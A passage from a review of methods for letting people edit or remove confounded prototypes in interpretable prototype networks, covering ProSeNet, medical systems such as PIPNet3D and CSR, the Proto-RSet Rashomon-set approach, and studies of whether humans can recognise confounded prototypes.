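Editing prototypes by hand predates PIP-Net. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, a prototype network for sequences such as restaurant reviews, heartbeats and records of car faults. Its prototypes are sequences from the training data, or shortened versions of them, and users can add, rewrite or delete them. Retraining then updates the encoder, which plays the role of the backbone, while the users' prototypes stay fixed.

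Ming and colleagues showed people a restaurant review and asked which of three prototypes expressed the most similar sentiment. The network's choice matched the most popular answer 61.8% of the time. The researchers then replaced 13 prototypes and deleted 5, based on the questions where the network had disagreed with people. Agreement rose to 68.2% in a second round, and accuracy on the reviews stayed almost the same.

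Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, built a similar system, iProto-Trex, on language models. It retrains only the last layer after a user removes, adds or replaces a prototype, which makes it closer to Nauta and colleagues' method. Users who are less sure can set a certainty between 0 and 1, and training then pulls the old prototype towards the suggested one only until their similarity reaches that value. In one example, a user replaced a rambling complaint about customer service with "They offer a bad service." Accuracy on reviews was 93.6% before and 93.8% after.

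Both systems aimed to make prototypes easier to understand, and neither experiment involved a known confound. Stable accuracy shows that people can edit the prototypes without damaging the network, but not that the edits correct a mistake. Friedrich and colleagues also measured accuracy without the most important prototype for each film review. It fell from 80% to 70% with one language model and from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, with another. These networks had only ten prototypes, so removing one left few others to base a prediction on.

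### Clinicians' judgements in later medical systems

*Explainable Interactive Machine Learning Medical Image Analysis* (Parise and Mac Namee, 2024) proposes letting medical experts accept or reject prototypes during active learning, in which software repeatedly selects the images it is least certain about and asks a person to label them. Parise and Mac Namee have so far tested only the image selection, using simulated labels instead of experts. In their plan, rejected prototypes would disappear from the explanations, but the network could still use them. This might make the explanations clearer, but it would also hide a confound without switching it off.

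De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) used radiologists' opinions to decide which prototypes to disable in *PIPNet3D*, which adapts PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans. They trained five networks to detect Alzheimer's disease, using different splits of 550 scans. The networks had 35 prototypes in total. Two radiologists rated each prototype on a six-point scale for whether it lay in a region the disease typically affects and whether its appearance fitted the class it supported. The researchers then disabled the prototypes whose appearance did not fit.

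Disabling prototypes left average balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, at 82%. The reported ratings imply that only about four prototypes were disabled, so a large change was unlikely. At least one of them was a medical mistake rather than a confound. The model treated it as evidence of a healthy brain, but it showed enlarged ventricles, which both radiologists took as a sign of Alzheimer's. About ten prototypes lay in regions the disease doesn't typically affect, where a confound might be more likely, but location was not a reason for disabling them. De Santi and colleagues warn that a prototype without visible signs of disease may reflect a real pattern that people can't see.

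*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. Its network, CSR, learns 100 prototypes for each of 14 named findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid in the lung, and uses them to detect tuberculosis. A doctor reviewed the prototypes and discarded those that showed shortcuts, reducing their number from 1,400 to 1,386.

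Huy and colleagues checked whether the prototype that contributed most to a tuberculosis diagnosis had its strongest match inside the area marked as diseased. It did in 60.9% of images before the doctor's review and 79.5% after. Removing 1% of the prototypes presumably made such a difference because a few of them had dominated many diagnoses. F1 fell slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0. The researchers suspect that the original network scored higher because it relied on shortcuts, which is plausible, but they had no clean test set to confirm it.

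CSR also lets a doctor reject a finding in a single image, which sets the similarity scores of that finding's prototypes to zero for that image only. When a medical student did this in cases where the network was undecided, F1 rose from 94.4 to 95.1. This correction has to be repeated for every patient, but it is less likely to disable a prototype that is useful elsewhere.

For comparison, PIP-Net's most important tuberculosis prototype matched inside the diseased area in only 19.5% of images, although the network's F1 was 94.0. Disabling every irrelevant prototype might leave such a network with very little to classify with. In one run on mammograms, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* found that only 16 of PIP-Net's 48 prototypes were relevant. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) trained PIP-Net to recognise 14 labels on chest X-rays and got meaningful predictions for just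 two. *PiPViT* (Oghbaie, Araújo and Bogunović, 2025), which presents a related design for retinal scans, describes PIP-Net as still prone to shortcuts and changes the training to try to prevent them, instead of relying on later correction.

The Dutch hospital group has since tested an interface that lets medical staff give feedback on PIP-Net's hip-fracture predictions (Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts*). Users can accept or reject an explanation and draw corrections on the image to help train the model further. Nauta and colleagues had hoped to avoid such annotations, and they had a familiar problem here. Some users drew areas too large to be useful for training, and others drew them too small. Most users liked the interface, but all of them preferred the predictions and explanations of YOLO,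 a standard object-detection network included for comparison.

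## Choosing among equally accurate models that omit the prototype

Setting a prototype's last-layer weight to zero leaves the other weights fitted to a network that still used the prototype. Retraining can adjust them, but it takes much longer and the confound may return. Donnelly and colleagues designed Proto-RSet to avoid both problems. Before anyone gives feedback, it computes a large set of networks that fit the training data about equally well. When a person rejects a prototype, it rules out every network that uses that prototype and offers one of the remaining networks.

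### The case against retraining

Retraining is slow partly because a doctor who objects to a prototype has to explain the problem to an engineer, who adds a loss or a constraint to the training procedure, trains a new network and shows it to the doctor. A few rounds of this can take days or weeks. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interaction bottleneck. Asking for all the objections at the start wouldn't help much, because experts often can't fully describe what they need from a model (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*).

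The engineer's part also takes skill. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that prototype networks have been difficult to train because the results depend heavily on the training settings. In the chest X-ray experiment with ProtoPDebug, for example, the researchers had to reduce the weights of two losses partway through.

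The new network may still not do what the doctor asked. For example, ProtoPDebug's penalty discourages forbidden matches but doesn't rule them out.

### Many models for the same data

Different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that presents four views of the same murder. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose loss is close to the lowest possible, and Proto-RSet takes its name from it.

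Rudin and colleagues illustrate the effect with credit records. They used seven methods to predict who would default on a loan, and the resulting models were all 70% to 74% accurate. But the models relied on different information. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, increased one model's loss by 18% and another's by only 1%.

If future data resemble the training data, statistical theory suggests that equally complex models from this set will perform about equally well, so developers can pick any of them. The choice matters when the training data contain a confound, and someone who knows what an auklet looks like can choose a network that uses the wing over one that uses the blue square.

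### An ellipsoid of last-layer weights

Nobody can compute the full set of good prototype networks, because a backbone has too many weights and they interact in complicated ways. Donnelly and colleagues therefore keep the backbone and prototypes of one trained network fixed and vary only the last-layer weights. Each image is then represented by a list of similarity scores, and fitting the weights is logistic regression, a standard statistical problem. Its loss is bowl-shaped, so an optimiser can reliably find the lowest point.

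Near that point, a quadratic formula approximates the loss:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

Here *w* is the list of last-layer weights and *w\** is the list with the lowest loss. *H*, the Hessian, is a square table of numbers that describes how the loss curves upwards as the weights change, singly and in pairs. The superscript T means the first list is written as a row, so the multiplication gives a single number. The formula has no slope term because the slope is zero where the loss is lowest.

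A network belongs to the set if its loss is no higher than a set limit. In most of the experiments, this limit was 1.1 times the lowest loss. Under the quadratic formula, the weights that meet the limit form an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) centred on *w\**, with one dimension for each weight.

The Hessian could be a very large table. A ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes has 400,000 last-layer weights, so the table would have 160 billion entries and take up 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this by letting each prototype count only towards its own class. That leaves one weight per prototype and a table of 16 megabytes. (They give the two sizes as 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, but those figures are correct only in bits, which are an eighth of a byte.)

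The restriction also removes ProtoPNet's negative weights. Donnelly and colleagues say that many practitioners prefer this anyway.

### The cost of removing a prototype

Suppose a class has two prototypes, each with a best weight of 1, and H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. If the weights change by *a* and *b*, the formula gives an increase in loss of

a² + ab + b²

Removing the first prototype changes its weight from 1 to 0, so a = −1 and the loss rises by 1 − b + b². Plain zeroing leaves the other weight unchanged, so b = 0 and the loss rises by 1. The smallest possible increase is 0.75, at b = 0.5, so the best network without the first prototype gives the remaining one a weight of 1.5.

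The off-diagonal entry in *H*, which is 1 in this example, determines how well one prototype can replace the other. The table shows the effect of other values.

| Off-diagonal number | New weight of the remaining prototype | Increase in loss | Increase with plain zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Removing a prototype harms the model least when another prototype carries the same information. The off-diagonal entry for two prototypes of the same class is large if both match strongly in the same images, especially images that the network is unsure how to classify.

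The networks that don't use a prototype lie on the plane where its weight is zero, and the software looks for the part of the ellipsoid that lies on this plane. Suppose the lowest loss in the example is 2, so the limit is 2.2, which allows a rise of 0.2. If the off-diagonal number is 1.8, removing the prototype raises the loss by only 0.19, so the plane cuts through the ellipsoid. Lowering that number to 1 makes the plane miss the ellipsoid, and the software reports that the user can't remove the prototype without exceeding the limit.

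The intersection of a plane and an ellipsoid is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove other prototypes in the same way. But the limit on the loss stays the same, so each removal reduces how much the next one can raise it. After the removal that raises the loss by 0.19, the loss could rise by only another 0.01.

Hassibi and Stork used the same calculation more than thirty years earlier, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, to make networks smaller. Their procedure repeatedly deleted the weight whose removal would increase the error least and adjusted all the others at the same time, without retraining. On three small benchmark problems, it matched the accuracy of the original networks with 10% to 38% of their weights. In Proto-RSet, a person chooses which prototype to delete based on what it shows, and the calculation determines how to adjust the rest.

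The adjustments can be large. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird networks, removing a prototype of the Least Auklet, another small seabird, raised the weight of a second prototype from 5.0 to 9.0.

Removing a prototype may not remove a confound that a second prototype also shows. If two auklet prototypes both match the blue square, removing one barely lowers accuracy, because the other can take over its weight. The network then relies on the square about as much as before, until the user removes the other prototype too.

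Users can also require a prototype to have a minimum weight. The networks that meet such a requirement no longer form an ellipsoid, which makes later removals harder to calculate, so the software applies these requirements after all the removals.

### What the guarantee covers

Donnelly and colleagues write that Proto-RSet guarantees accuracy and meets a user's constraints whenever a well-performing model can meet them. The guarantee holds for removal, because a removed prototype's weight is exactly zero. It is otherwise limited, because the set includes only networks with the same backbone and prototypes. A network with different prototypes might meet constraints that none of these can.

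The ellipsoid is also an approximation. Zhong and colleagues developed the method for generalised additive models, which make predictions by adding up a separate curve for each variable. They started with the ellipsoid given by the quadratic formula and adjusted it until nearly all the models inside it met the limit. On four datasets, the adjusted ellipsoid contained a larger share of good models than an unadjusted one of the same size, although the difference shrank as the limit loosened. Proto-RSet uses the unadjusted version, so some of the networks it produces may exceed the limit.

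I think the bigger weakness is that the limit applies to the loss on the training images, which contain the confound. Suppose the lowest loss is 0.10, which means a probability of about 90% for the correct class on a typical image. A limit 20% higher, 0.12, means about 89%. A network that uses the wing instead of the blue square might give the correct class only 80% on the training images. It would then fall outside the set, even if it did much better on images without squares.

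Donnelly and colleagues partly allow for this. In their experiment with deliberately added confounds, they raised the limit from 1.1 to 1.2 times the lowest loss because the training loss was a less accurate guide to performance. But a developer who doesn't know about a confound can't tell how much to loosen the limit.

### Removing prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues first tested whether people could remove prototypes without damaging the network. They trained 18 networks, one for each combination of six backbones and three collections of photographs (birds, cars and dogs). Finding good settings took 72 hours of computing for each network. Working out the set of alternatives then took less than 20 minutes.

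They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each network and compared Proto-RSet with four alternatives:

- plain zeroing, which sets the prototype's weights to zero and changes nothing else
- zeroing followed by retraining of the last layer, with a penalty on the weights of the removed prototypes
- hard removal, which takes the prototypes out completely and refits the other last-layer weights
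- ProtoPDebug

Accuracy on the test photographs stayed the same or rose slightly with Proto-RSet, and each removal took a few seconds at most. Simply setting the prototypes' weights to zero was faster but made the networks much less accurate. Retraining with a penalty didn't fully remove the prototypes, because some of their weights increased again, and their total weight was larger when more prototypes were removed.

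Donnelly and colleagues write that hard removal was the only alternative that did not lose accuracy, although in a figure caption they write this about retraining with a penalty. Both methods adjust the remaining weights, and this probably preserves accuracy in Proto-RSet too. If so, the ellipsoid's main advantages over hard removal are that it is faster and warns users when a removal would substantially reduce accuracy.

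Most randomly chosen prototypes are presumably not confounded, so this experiment shows that removal does little harm but not that it corrects anything.

### Squares in 100 species of bird

For a test with real users, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species and left the other 100 species unaltered. Each square was a fifth of the photograph's width and height and appeared at a random position. The validation photographs, used to measure accuracy, had no squares. Bontempelli and colleagues had earlier used squares in only three species.

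They trained many networks and chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign that it relied on the squares. To confirm this, they looked at its 1,509 prototypes and called 27 clearly confounded. For each of these, the highlighted box and the three training patches that matched most strongly all lay entirely on squares.

That is a small number for 100 species with squares. It may be partly because the 100 colours were evenly spaced across the spectrum, so some species had squares of almost the same colour. The network also measured matches by cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, so an exact match with a square had less of an advantage over a loose match with a wing than it does under ProtoPNet's original formula.

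The participants came from Prolific and had no special training. The researchers asked them to remove, as quickly as possible, every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured patch. The software they used updated the network through Proto-RSet. The researchers offered $15 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for finding all the errors within half an hour. Four participants earned the bonus.

The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished, either for finding two or fewer of the 27 confounded prototypes or for removing more than two prototypes that came from photographs without squares. The results therefore show Proto-RSet's performance with feedback that had passed a quality check.

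The remaining 31 participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, three times as many as the researchers had labeled clearly confounded. Their sessions lasted an average of 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing.

The researchers then removed the same prototypes with three other methods. The table gives the average computing time and the change in accuracy on the validation photographs. The figures after ± are standard deviations across participants.

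| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Plain zeroing | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Zeroing, then retraining the last layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Donnelly and colleagues emphasise that Proto-RSet took about a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's time. ProtoPDebug's time covers a single run with all of a participant's feedback, while Proto-RSet's covers every update during the session. Retraining ProtoPDebug after each round of feedback would take much longer. However, ProtoPDebug relies on repeated rounds to catch new confounds, which a single run doesn't allow.

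Proto-RSet was only four times as fast as retraining the last layer and about equally accurate. The speed advantage would still matter in practice, because waiting eight minutes after every few clicks would make a half-hour session impossible. Hard removal would have been a useful addition to this table, since it keeps rejected prototypes out and adjusts the remaining weights.

The result for plain zeroing shows how much that adjustment matters. Plain zeroing reduced PIP-Net's accuracy much less on skin lesions, but that task had only two classes. With 200 species, several of which may look alike, a small shift in the balance between classes can more easily change the prediction.

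ProtoPDebug had the highest average accuracy, but its results varied enormously. Donnelly and colleagues point out that it sometimes made the network much worse. Since the average change was still positive, it must have improved other networks. Retraining can change the prototypes themselves, so it can produce gains that changing only the last layer cannot, but also much larger losses. Proto-RSet's results were far more predictable, but on average it did not improve accuracy on photographs without squares.

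### Confounded prototypes that remained

To check whether the networks had followed the feedback, Donnelly and colleagues randomly selected one participant who had found all 27 clearly confounded prototypes. They used this person's feedback to correct one network with ProtoPDebug and another with Proto-RSet. They then counted the prototypes whose highlighted box still lay mostly on a square, which is a looser definition of a confounded prototype than the one used to identify the 27.

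| | Confounded prototypes left | Share of all prototypes | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 21 | 6.3% | about 330 |
| Proto-RSet | 7 | 0.5% | about 1,400 |

Dividing the counts by the shares gives implied totals that differ greatly between the two networks, so comparing the shares is misleading. ProtoPDebug's share of confounded prototypes was more than twelve times the other network's, but it left only three times as many of them. Retraining may have moved many of ProtoPDebug's prototypes onto the same patches, leaving fewer distinct ones.

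Neither figure shows how strongly the networks still relied on the squares. Seven prototypes with large weights could have more influence than 21 with small ones, and each prototype probably matters more in a network with only 330.

More importantly, the seven confounded prototypes in Proto-RSet's network remained only because the participant hadn't rejected them. With ProtoPDebug, a confounded prototype could remain or return even after the participant had rejected it. Plain zeroing and hard removal would have kept rejected prototypes out as reliably as Proto-RSet did, so this comparison supports acting on the last-layer weights in general rather than Proto-RSet specifically. It also uses only one person's feedback.

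### A prototype the software would not remove

Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven categories. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) reports 10,015 images, while Donnelly and colleagues refer to 11,720.

The researchers, who describe themselves as non-experts in this area, judged that ten of their network's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine without difficulty, which left 12 and raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tenth seemed to be confounded, but the software reported that no network in the set omitted it.

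To test this warning, they removed the prototype by hand, computed a new set from the altered network and repeated the other nine removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%.

According to *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles*, 6,705 of the collection's images show ordinary moles. If the test images had the same mix, a program that answered "mole" every time would be right about 67% of the time. The original network was only slightly more accurate than that, and the one without the tenth prototype was considerably less accurate. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning* warns that accuracy alone can be misleading for this collection and recommends measures that take the rarer categories into account.

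Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the software correctly identified an unreasonable request. The drop in accuracy shows that the network depended heavily on the prototype, but a network can depend just as heavily on a confound. The warning is useful because it alerts the user that removing the prototype will substantially reduce accuracy. But it doesn't show whether the prototype represents something medically relevant, so a user who took it as advice to keep the prototype might leave the most influential confound in place.

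The researchers later found a way to remove the tenth suspect prototype, which had been indispensable only because the network had nothing to replace it with. They added 25 new prototypes, which the software took from random patches of the training images, and recomputed the set. Nine of the new prototypes showed mostly background, so the researchers removed those along with all ten of the original suspect prototypes. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original, 70.4%.

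Adding prototypes is much faster than retraining and keeps the user's earlier feedback, but the new prototypes still depend on the same backbone's features. The user also has more to check, since over a third of the new prototypes in this case showed background.

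## Can people recognise a confounded prototype?

Most of these correction methods depend on people judging prototypes by their pictures. These judgements are reliable only if the picture shows what the network responds to and the viewer can tell whether that is relevant.

### Confounds that anyone can see

People can easily tell that sky, branches and coloured squares aren't part of a bird, even if they know nothing about birds. Lay judges reached 96% agreement on the backgrounds in bird photographs, but they all looked at the same highlighted pictures and could still have shared a mistake. Enouen and Galhotra's experiment is better evidence that people judge correctly. CBDebug raised accuracy on the hardest group of images by acting on students' verdicts, which would be unlikely if most of the verdicts had been wrong.

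A verdict on one picture may also hold for others. Chen and colleagues found that the image patches closest to three of their prototypes showed only albatross heads for one, yellow wing stripes for another and gulls' feet for the third. They write that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing.

Some people struggle to recognise even obvious confounds. Donnelly and colleagues used large coloured squares as confounds and rejected 20 of their 51 participants. The other 31 removed three times as many prototypes as the researchers had called clearly confounded.

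### Pictures that highlight the wrong pixels

ProtoPNet shows a prototype by enlarging its activation map and drawing a box around the strongest 5%. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, identify two faults in this procedure. It treats a cell in one corner of the grid as corresponding to the same corner of the photograph, regardless of how the backbone processes the image. It also ignores the cell's receptive field, the pixels that can affect it. In most of the backbones used in earlier work, the average receptive field is the entire image, and the smallest covers about 70% of it. The box therefore shows only a small part of what may have produced the match.

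Carmichael and colleagues built PIXPNet, a network that uses backbones with smaller receptive fields and a corrected map that assigns each cell's score to all the pixels in its receptive field. To compare the maps, they started with an image of random noise and restored the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. With a better map, the prototype's similarity score should return to its original value sooner.

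| Backbone | Average receptive field (% of image) | Pixels needed, usual map (%) | Pixels needed, corrected map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cut short | 15.7 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| VGG-19, cut short | 22.8 | 99.9 | 21.4 |
| VGG-19 | 70.4 | 92.9 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50, cut short | 69.8 | 97.8 | 72.8 |

This test is strict because it continues until every important pixel is found, even if a map misses only a few. On a measure that gives credit for partial recovery, the usual map scored 0.80 and the corrected one 0.94 for the shortened VGG-19. The usual map therefore includes many of the important pixels but misses others.

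A faulty map can make a sound prototype look confounded. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tests this on bird photographs with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. It compares the usual enlarged similarity map with Smoothgrads and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), two methods that trace a similarity score back through the backbone to individual pixels. For each map, a prototype counted as background if less than 5% of the highest-valued 2% of pixels lay on the bird.

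| Prototypes that appear to show background (%) | Usual map | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, whole photographs | 35.4 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| ProtoPNet with VGG-19, cropped photographs | 15.4 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, cropped photographs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A reviewer using the usual map would reject more than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes, while PRP suggests that only one should be rejected. To test which map was more accurate, Xu-Darme and colleagues masked each map's highest-ranked pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measured the similarity score again. With the usual map, ProtoTree's scores stayed at 98% of their original value on average, so the highlighted pixels had little effect on the score. With PRP, the scores fell to about 77%.

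However, the 5% threshold is lenient. A prototype with 90% of its strongest pixels on a branch would still count as showing the bird, so the 0.5% figure doesn't rule out a contribution from branches. The usual map also did much better for ProtoPNet, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph. Most of the feedback methods use ProtoPNet, so the ProtoTree result exaggerates the problem for them, at least on cropped images.

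A false verdict of "confounded" throws away good evidence. With ProtoPDebug it also puts the wrong patch on the forbidden list.

People can also make the opposite mistake and accept a confounded prototype, which leaves the confound in place. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced PRP and applied it to a ProtoPNet trained on images where some horse photographs carry a watermark. The usual map for one horse prototype highlighted a corner containing both grass and text, and PRP showed that the text was responsible. On another photograph, the usual map spread across the whole image, while PRP again picked out the watermark. Someone who saw only the usual map of that second photograph would have had little reason to reject the prototype.

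The box can also hide a confound. Davoodi and colleagues show an example in which the activation lies on separate patches of background, but the rectangle around them includes the foreground. For this reason, they outlined the activated area itself in their study.

### Confounds that leave no visible trace

A map that highlights exactly the right pixels can still mislead, because it shows where a match is but not which property of those pixels produced it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves traces that people barely notice. They heavily compressed all the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, chosen at random. This could easily happen by accident when a collection combines photographs from different sources.

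They then tested the networks on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the original photographs. The table also gives results for ordinary training and for a remedy that compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original test photographs | 75.8 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| 100 species compressed in training and test | 80.2 | 82.1 | 81.1 |
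| 100 species compressed in training only | 44.8 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Random compression in training, original test photographs | 76.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Compression helped the networks as long as it was correlated with the species, and accuracy collapsed without it. A network with 80% accuracy would score 40% if it failed on every bird from the compressed half and did as well as before on the rest, so the networks had come to depend on the compression traces for most of those species.

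The prototypes still looked like parts of birds, so a reviewer who saw a head matched to another head would approve it. Approval therefore means that the prototype is in the right place, but not that the network uses the shape or colour of what is there. Random compression worked well, but a developer would only think of it after suspecting that compression was the problem.

In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues made prototypes match in the wrong places. They took photographs that a network classified correctly and changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. They calculated the changes so that a prototype of a head, for example, would match the bird's stomach better than its head. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs. It worked for at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with one backbone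 and 93% with another.

This shows that two patches that look nothing alike to a person can be almost identical to the network. It is weaker evidence about everyday feedback, because ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to fool the network. Training the networks to resist such noise cut the success rates to 34% and 27% but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

### Prototypes that match more than one thing

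Even if the picture of a prototype is accurate and the confound is visible, a person's verdict on it still fails if the prototype matches something different in another image. Davoodi and colleagues studied this with Mechanical Turk workers, using six kinds of prototype network and photographs of birds, cars, cats, dogs, and the wild relatives of cats and dogs. They also included ACE, a method that finds recurring image parts without classifying anything.

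In one task, workers saw two prototypes side by side and chose the one that better highlighted an identifying part of the subject, or answered "both" or "none". In another, they saw a prototype next to the patch it matched in a new image and decided whether the two showed the same thing. The researchers used the most important prototypes for each image, so these matches affected the network's answer.

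| | Prototypes that workers accepted (%) | Matches that workers found similar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

TesNet's result is the most worrying for feedback on prototypes. Workers accepted almost all of its prototypes, but in more than half of the cases the matching patch showed something else. A person could therefore approve a prototype because its picture shows a wing, without knowing that it matches a branch in another photograph.

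Davoodi and colleagues explain that poor matches can arise because training only requires each image to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, even if the match isn't close in absolute terms. They noticed the problem most clearly in a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven classes, which was about 88% accurate although its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched.

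The workers weren't looking for confounds, and a low score doesn't imply one, since a prototype that covers a whole bird could fail the first task for being too broad. But the results conflict with Chen and colleagues' impression that nearest patches share a meaning. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues looked at the closest patches in the whole collection, where matches should be best, while Davoodi and colleagues looked at matches in particular test images.

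People predicted the networks' answers well, guessing ProtoPNet's choice of class 96% of the time when given the ten best-matching prototypes for an image. However, each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, so participants could have found the answer by comparing the numbers without understanding the pictures.

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, removed that shortcut by turning the task into a game of "Guess who?". Fifteen people saw the prototypes for a class of everyday objects, such as toasters, mosques or snowmobiles, and chose the class from a list of ten. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, whose prototypes don't belong to particular classes. But only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's struck all 15 participants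 as useful for identifying the class.

A high score in this game doesn't show that the prototypes are free of confounds. Several of the snowmobile prototypes showed background, which Sinhamahapatra and colleagues note can help people recognise the class. Snow often appears with snowmobiles, so it is both a useful clue and a confound. People may therefore approve a patch of snow if asked whether it helps identify the object, but will reject it if asked whether it shows part of the object, as ProtoPDebug's judges did with branches and sky.

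The researchers also found mixed prototypes. One prototype for a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and sometimes the whole vehicle. In artificial scenes of simple solid shapes, some prototypes combined parts of a cube and a cone, and all the prototypes for one class showed background, although the network was still highly accurate.

### Medical prototypes

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Shreyasi Pathak and colleagues used radiologists' markings to measure how much correction the prototypes needed. They trained three kinds of prototype network on a public collection of mammograms and found the ten training patches that best matched each prototype. They called a prototype relevant if at least one of the ten patches contained the centre of a marked abnormality.

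| | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant prototypes (%) | 36 | 30 | 28 |
| Average purity of relevant prototypes (%) | 37 | 22 | 31 |
| Overlap with marked region, top prototype | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Overlap with marked region, top ten prototypes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Around two thirds of the prototypes failed this easy test. For ProtoPNet, the share that failed varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Purity is the share of the ten patches that show the prototype's most common type of abnormality, either a mass or a calcification (a small deposit of calcium). Even among the relevant prototypes, only two to four of the ten patches showed that type.

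Overlap here means intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (SPIE Medical Imaging, 2025) used the same measure to compare prototypes with boxes that physicians had drawn on mammograms and images of colorectal polyps. The average was 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so some prototypes matched the boxes well and many hardly matched them at all.

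A patch can have a low overlap score because it is badly placed or because it is small. A patch the same size as the lesion that covers 40% of it scores 0.25. A patch that lies wholly inside the lesion and covers a quarter of it gets the same score, though it may show the lesion's most informative detail. The mammogram figures for relevance are easier to interpret because they don't penalise small patches.

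Irrelevant prototypes aren't necessarily confounded. Pathak and colleagues found prototypes for the black area around the breast, edges, the chest muscle and normal tissue, and some of these still had weight in the classification. A lay reviewer could safely reject the black area. Normal tissue is harder to judge because its density may reveal the patient's age, which only a specialist would recognise.

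Results from chest X-rays are similar. In *GRAPE*, Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) checked how often the strongest match for tuberculosis fell inside the marked lesion. It did in 11.7% of cases for their own network and 5.3% for PIP-Net, although PIP-Net was very accurate. Their version of Huy and colleagues' network reached 7.7%, whereas Huy's group had measured 60.9% for the original before a doctor reviewed it. The gap suggests these figures depend heavily on how researchers train and test the network. The maps in *GRAPE* also had only 7 by 7 cells, which makes a near miss likely.

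Even with a trauma surgeon's help, Nauta and colleagues couldn't decide whether one of their main hip-fracture prototypes showed useful evidence or a shortcut. Huy and colleagues argue that once a network is trained, experts must guess what its unnamed patches mean, and that this is unmanageable for fine medical detail.

Recent clinical studies don't show how often specialists would catch a confound, because researchers tend to ask other questions. The radiologist in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* judged 20 of 30 matches clinically similar to their prototypes. *ProtoSSL* (2026) asked people whether prototypes from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, were good examples of a diagnosis and convincing matches for a new recording. A prototype could pass both tests and still depend on the recording device. A doctor did look for shortcuts among Huy and colleagues' 1,400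 prototypes and discarded 14, but nobody knew how many shortcuts there were.

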